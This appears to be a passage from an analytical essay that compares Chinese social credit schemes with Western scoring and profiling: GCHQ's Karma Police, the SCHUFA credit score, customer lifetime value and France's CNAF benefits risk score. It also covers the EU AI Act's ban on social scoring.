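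Public approval may also depend on what people know. Surveys have found that almost 80% of Chinese citizens support social credit. In 2019 Xu, Kostka and Cao ran an experiment with 750 students at three elite universities, telling some of them that the system could punish people who criticised the government. This lowered support by 12%. Telling students about its role in keeping order, such as punishing a drunk driver, did not raise support. Only 2.8% of the roughly 650 state media reports the researchers examined included anything negative.

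### The schemes that remain

Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and writes that few people use them. This seems to conflict with the police monitoring in Meritown, but the two accounts cover different periods. Meritown's rules date from 2019 and the fieldwork ended in 2022, while Brussee describes what was left after the government imposed further restrictions in December 2021. His comparison may be right about later schemes, but it doesn't fit the Meritown that Liu and Rona-Tas studied, where people could be denied a promotion at work for having too few points.

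The 2024 data from Chen and Grossklags mostly support Brussee. Cities offered rewards such as cheaper parking and library loans without a deposit, and often mentioned no penalties for low scores. But some deducted points. In Changde, residents lost 30 points for smoking where it was banned and earned 20 for donating to charity. Hangzhou's scheme had more than five million registered users, and the city did not disclose how it calculated their scores.

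Chen and Grossklags also note that ten cities agreed in 2022 to work towards recognising one another's scores. They think such arrangements could lead to nationwide social control without a single national system.

At least one scheme that deducted points was still running in September 2026. Dazhong News (2026), a regional outlet, reported that Rencheng, a district of the city of Jining, had files on all 830,000 of its adults and sorted people into nine levels. Residents gain points for volunteering and donations and lose them for tax evasion, broken commitments and administrative penalties. Every 10 points gained can raise a resident's borrowing limit by 10,000 yuan and lower the interest rate by up to 0.2 percentage points.

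The article is promotional and mentions no punishments for low scores. But if points bring cheaper credit, losing them makes credit more expensive, whether or not the district calls that a punishment. Rencheng's system also seems less voluntary than a loyalty programme, since it keeps a file on every adult.

Schemes that rely on rewards can still be unfair. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, analyses 135 interviews and 2.36 million participation records from Longshan, a scheme in northern China. Most residents took part only occasionally, through community activities that earned few points. The highest scorers were *dama*, older women with plenty of free time and good connections to the people who ran the scheme. Some cleaners and maintenance workers also had free time and took part repeatedly, but their scores stayed near zero, mainly because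 they lacked those connections.

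## Scoring and profiling in Western countries

In Scientific American, Helbing and his co-authors claimed that the West was on "a similar path" to China, citing credit checks and personalised prices. They also cited the British programme Karma Police as a sign that institutions were watching everyone. In his 2020 interview with Velev, Helbing presented customer lifetime value, a company's estimate of how much profit a customer will bring, as the Western counterpart of China's social credit score.

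The example of shops varying their prices is hard to assess because the manifesto does not name a shop that did so or say by how much. There is far more evidence about Karma Police and credit checks. France's family benefits agency, which gives claimants a risk score, is also a good test case because it is part of the state and the people it scores depend on it for money.

### Karma Police

GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, drew up plans for a program called Karma Police in 2007 and 2008. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked the documents describing it, and The Intercept (2015) published them. According to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *GCHQ's Karma Police*, the aim was to match every user GCHQ could see with every website they visited, which would produce "a web browsing profile for every visible user on the internet".

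GCHQ used probes on fibre-optic cables to copy records of internet traffic into a store called Black Hole. Karma Police showed which IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, had visited a given website. To find out who was behind an address, an analyst entered it into another program, Mutant Broth. This searched intercepted cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser, for a matching username or email address. By 2012 GCHQ was storing about 50 billion records a day and usually kept them for 30 days to six months.

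In 2009 analysts used the system to study what more than 200,000 people in 185 countries listened to on internet radio. They wanted to know whether anyone was using radio stations to spread radical Islamic ideas, so they picked out stations that broadcast recitations from the Quran and looked up their listeners on Skype, Yahoo and Facebook. They chose one listener in Egypt for "profiling" and found that he had visited sites including a pornographic site, YouTube and a website about Islam.

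The analysts ended up with a list of websites. The Intercept describes searches and profiles, but no points, no ranking of the population and no effect on anyone's loans, job or travel. Helbing was therefore wrong to call Karma Police a Citizen Score in The Globalist. The manifesto's description of it as a "comprehensive screening of everyone's Internet use" was more accurate.

A score also steers people only if they know what lowers it. GCHQ kept Karma Police secret for about seven years, so the programme could hardly have discouraged anyone from listening to religious radio during that time. It may have begun to affect behaviour once the press exposed it. Ethan Zuckerman, who directed a media research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told The Intercept that people think and behave differently when they assume someone may be watching.

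Karma Police is better evidence for Helbing's fears about privacy and the presumption of innocence. The listener in Egypt came to GCHQ's attention for listening to a radio station, not for committing an offence. Analysts could search the records of people in Britain without a warrant if they wrote a short justification, and the agency audited only 10% of its targeting each year.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's former rules on bulk interception violated the rights to privacy and free expression. It did not rule on the Karma Police programme itself, so Helbing and colleagues were not quite right when they wrote in 2022 that the programme had been convicted of breaking the law.

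### Germany's SCHUFA score

Most people in Germany have to deal with the credit agency SCHUFA. It collects data from more than 10,000 companies, including banks, insurers, phone companies and utilities, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. People need a credit report to rent a flat, open a bank account or take out a loan. BIIA, a trade association for business information firms, says people with a poor score often have trouble getting a mobile phone contract.

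Credit scores are designed to predict whether people repay their debts, but landlords also look at them, so the scores influence where people live. Landlords have some reason to do this, since rent is also a regular payment.

The EU Court of Justice has made such scores easier to challenge. In case C-634/21, a lender rejected a loan applicant after a negative assessment from SCHUFA, which would not disclose how it had weighted the applicant's data. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, but SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and made no decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without this ruling, the applicant might not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the lender did not know how the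 score was calculated.

Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the agency considers its method a trade secret, it must show the method to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

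SCHUFA launched a new score on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, whereas the old method used about 250 data points. PwC Legal explains that people with no payment problems on record get 264 points for that alone, while those who have just settled a default get 100. According to Biallo (2026), a consumer finance site, SCHUFA says that age, sex, origin and name do not affect the score. People can view their data for free, and SCHUFA can now delete a single default after 18 months instead of 36 if the person settles it within 100 days.

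These changes answer Helbing's complaint about opaque algorithms, but not his complaint that a single number hides too much. The new score is more general than the six industry scores it replaces, under which a person could look risky to a bank but safer to a phone company. SCHUFA says the new score applies to banks, phone companies and shops alike, and that individuals and companies see the same figure for the first time. About a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, and SCHUFA expected about half to have done so by the end of 2026.

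Some people's ratings fell only because the scoring method changed. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good to good, acceptable or adequate, although their finances and payment habits had not changed. It is unclear from the complaints how common this was, but they show how much a rating depends on the chosen weights.

### Customer lifetime value

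In its simplest form, customer lifetime value depends on two figures: the yearly profit from a customer (m) and the chance that the customer stays for another year (r). Leaving out interest, the expected total is:

V = m + mr + mr² + … = m / (1 − r)

A customer who brings in 100 euros a year and has an 80% chance of staying is worth 500 euros. If the chance is 50%, the value falls to 200 euros. A company might use these values to decide who gets a discount or whose call to answer first.

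Helbing and colleagues go further, writing that such scores decide which products people can buy and at what price, or whether they get an offer at all. That would be serious if it kept people from getting insurance or electricity. Companies could plausibly use scores this way, but the claim is weak evidence that they have, because Helbing and colleagues do not name a company that has done so or a customer who was harmed.

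Even if companies use the figure this way, each makes its own estimate, so no single score applies to a customer everywhere. But customers usually don't know the figure exists, which makes it hard to contest.

### France's benefits score

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, gives claimants a risk score to decide whose files to check. It analyses the data of more than 32 million people each month, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), by the lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France. ENAR, a European anti-racism network, says that a low income, unemployment and receiving minimum income or disability benefits all raise the score.

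CNAF has used a new version since January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief by a French digital rights group and its allies, explains how it works. The agency calculates two scores from two years of data, one for the months in which it used a system for collecting monthly income data and one for the other months, and then takes a weighted average of the two.

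Each characteristic in the formula multiplies the odds of a problem in the file by a factor called its odds ratio. A hypothetical claimant with a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. A characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 doubles these to 2 to 19, a risk of about 9.5%.

Inspectors get a list of files ranked by score and check almost everyone in the top 1%. In 2021 the agency carried out 254,158 checks because of high scores, affecting about 1.9% of the 13.66 million households that received benefits. A high score leads to an inspection, which may reduce payments if the inspector finds an error, but the score alone does not reduce them.

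In 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Amnesty International (2024), one of the fifteen, published their application in English. Ten more had joined by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), and the national rights ombudsman has submitted an opinion.

Part of the case depends on the SCHUFA ruling. The claimants argue that the score is an automated decision because it largely determines who faces a check. CNAF replies that the score decides nothing and that inspectors do not see it. That reply is not very convincing, because the score can still affect who is checked if inspectors work from a list ranked by it.

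The other main issue is discrimination. An internal CNAF study of all claimants in 2024 found that recipients of several benefits, including minimum income, housing aid and support for disabled children, were over-represented among the highest 5% of scores. CNAF now disputes the study's reliability. It also says that the method by its nature targets low-income households more than wealthier ones, but targets those with no income less. CNAF adds that it needs the same data to calculate benefits.

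Needing a fact to calculate a benefit does not make it fair to treat that fact as grounds for suspicion. But the over-representation of poorer households does not by itself prove discrimination. These households are more likely to receive benefits that depend on a changing income, which probably produce more errors than fixed benefits. Checking a random sample of households would show how much of the gap these errors explain.

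CNAF published the code of the new version on 15 January 2026. It had earlier refused to disclose the algorithm it was using. The claimants expected a hearing that spring, but the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The French employment agency has been testing a similar tool. 24matins' *France Travail et l’IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026) reported that the tool analyses 26 criteria per file and could eventually profile more than six million people a month.

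### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. For the ban to apply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24*, the score must also lead to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* states that either kind of treatment meets this condition.

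The first condition nearly describes Helbing's Citizen Score, under which a person's reading habits would be a reason to refuse them a visa. Meritown's rules might also meet it, since they let a complaint to the authorities count against someone at work. However, the ban covers only AI systems, so it would not apply to a villager who adds up her neighbours' points on a calculator, as Yang Qiuyun did in Rongcheng.

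The guidelines also allow narrower scores. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lenders, insurers and fraud investigators may still score people for a clearly defined purpose if they follow the law. A credit score is allowed if it uses relevant financial data and does not lead to disproportionate treatment. On this reading, the French benefits score looks like permitted fraud detection, although its opponents could still argue that the checks are disproportionate. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reported that welfare agencies may not score people using unrelated data such as race. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide what the law allows.

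The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but penalties applied only from 2 August, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A score that the ban doesn't cover may still be illegal under data protection law, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, and the French claimants are relying on that law. Nothing in the AI Act would stop a programme like Karma Police, because the Act exempts systems used only for national security.

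### How close the Western cases come to a Citizen Score

| Case | Breadth of data | Single number | Effects in unrelated areas | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen Score, as Helbing describes it | Everything a person does | Yes | Loans, jobs and travel | Hardly any |
| Karma Police | Websites people visit | No | None known | None while it was secret |
| SCHUFA | Payments, debts and contracts | Yes | Some, such as renting a flat | Right to see data and get an explanation; courts |
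| Customer lifetime value | Mainly one company's customer records | Yes, but a different one for each company | None documented | Data protection law, if customers know about it |
| French benefits score | Income, family and benefits | Yes | None known from the score itself | Published code; court case pending |

None of the Western cases has all the features of a Citizen Score. Karma Police had the broadest data but did not score people, and the systems that do score people use much narrower data.

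bpb's *Personal Scoring in the EU*, an article published by Germany's civic education agency, gives a reason for this. It calls an all-encompassing citizen score "impractical and useless" because it would combine things that have nothing to do with each other. A lender who wants to know whether people will repay gains little from knowing how often they visit their parents. The article adds that countries with national identity numbers, such as Denmark and France, could have scored their citizens as early as the 1970s. If they had the means for decades and did not do it, technology alone is unlikely to push them into it now.

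This is a good argument about lenders and insurers, who lose money if their scores predict badly. It is less reassuring about governments, because Meritown could use its score to discourage petitions even if it measured trustworthiness poorly.

A defender of Western scoring can also argue that a narrow score under legal supervision differs in kind from a Citizen Score, because it has one purpose, someone can check whether it works, and a court can stop it. Helbing and his co-authors thought it "ultimately irrelevant" whether the state or companies set the rules, and EU law partly supports them. The ban on social scoring covers both the public and private sectors, as Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* notes, and the French claimants are using a ruling about a private credit agency against a public agency.

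But it does make some difference who is in charge, because a customer can leave a shop that treats them badly, and a family cannot switch to a different benefits agency. More importantly, their answer is about who does the scoring, while the defender's point is about how much a score covers. To answer that point, Helbing would have to show that narrow systems tend to spread into other parts of life.

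The best evidence for this comes from France and does not involve a score. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that the police request several thousand benefit checks a year through local anti-fraud committees, and that they need only suspect someone of claiming illegally. Some yellow vest protesters faced a check after the police arrested them at a demonstration. Inspectors can also ask the police what their files contain about a claimant. A former inspector said that colleagues checked whether a woman lived alone, as she claimed, by noting the number plates of cars outside her home and asking the police who owned them.

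La Quadrature du Net's account is not neutral, because it is a campaign group that went to court in November 2026 against the rules that allow these exchanges. Welfare agencies also have a legitimate reason to ask the police about fraud. But if the group's account is right, going to a demonstration in France can lead to an inspection of someone's benefits, and officials can make the connection with a phone call. Helbing expected a Citizen Score to create this kind of link between politics and livelihood.
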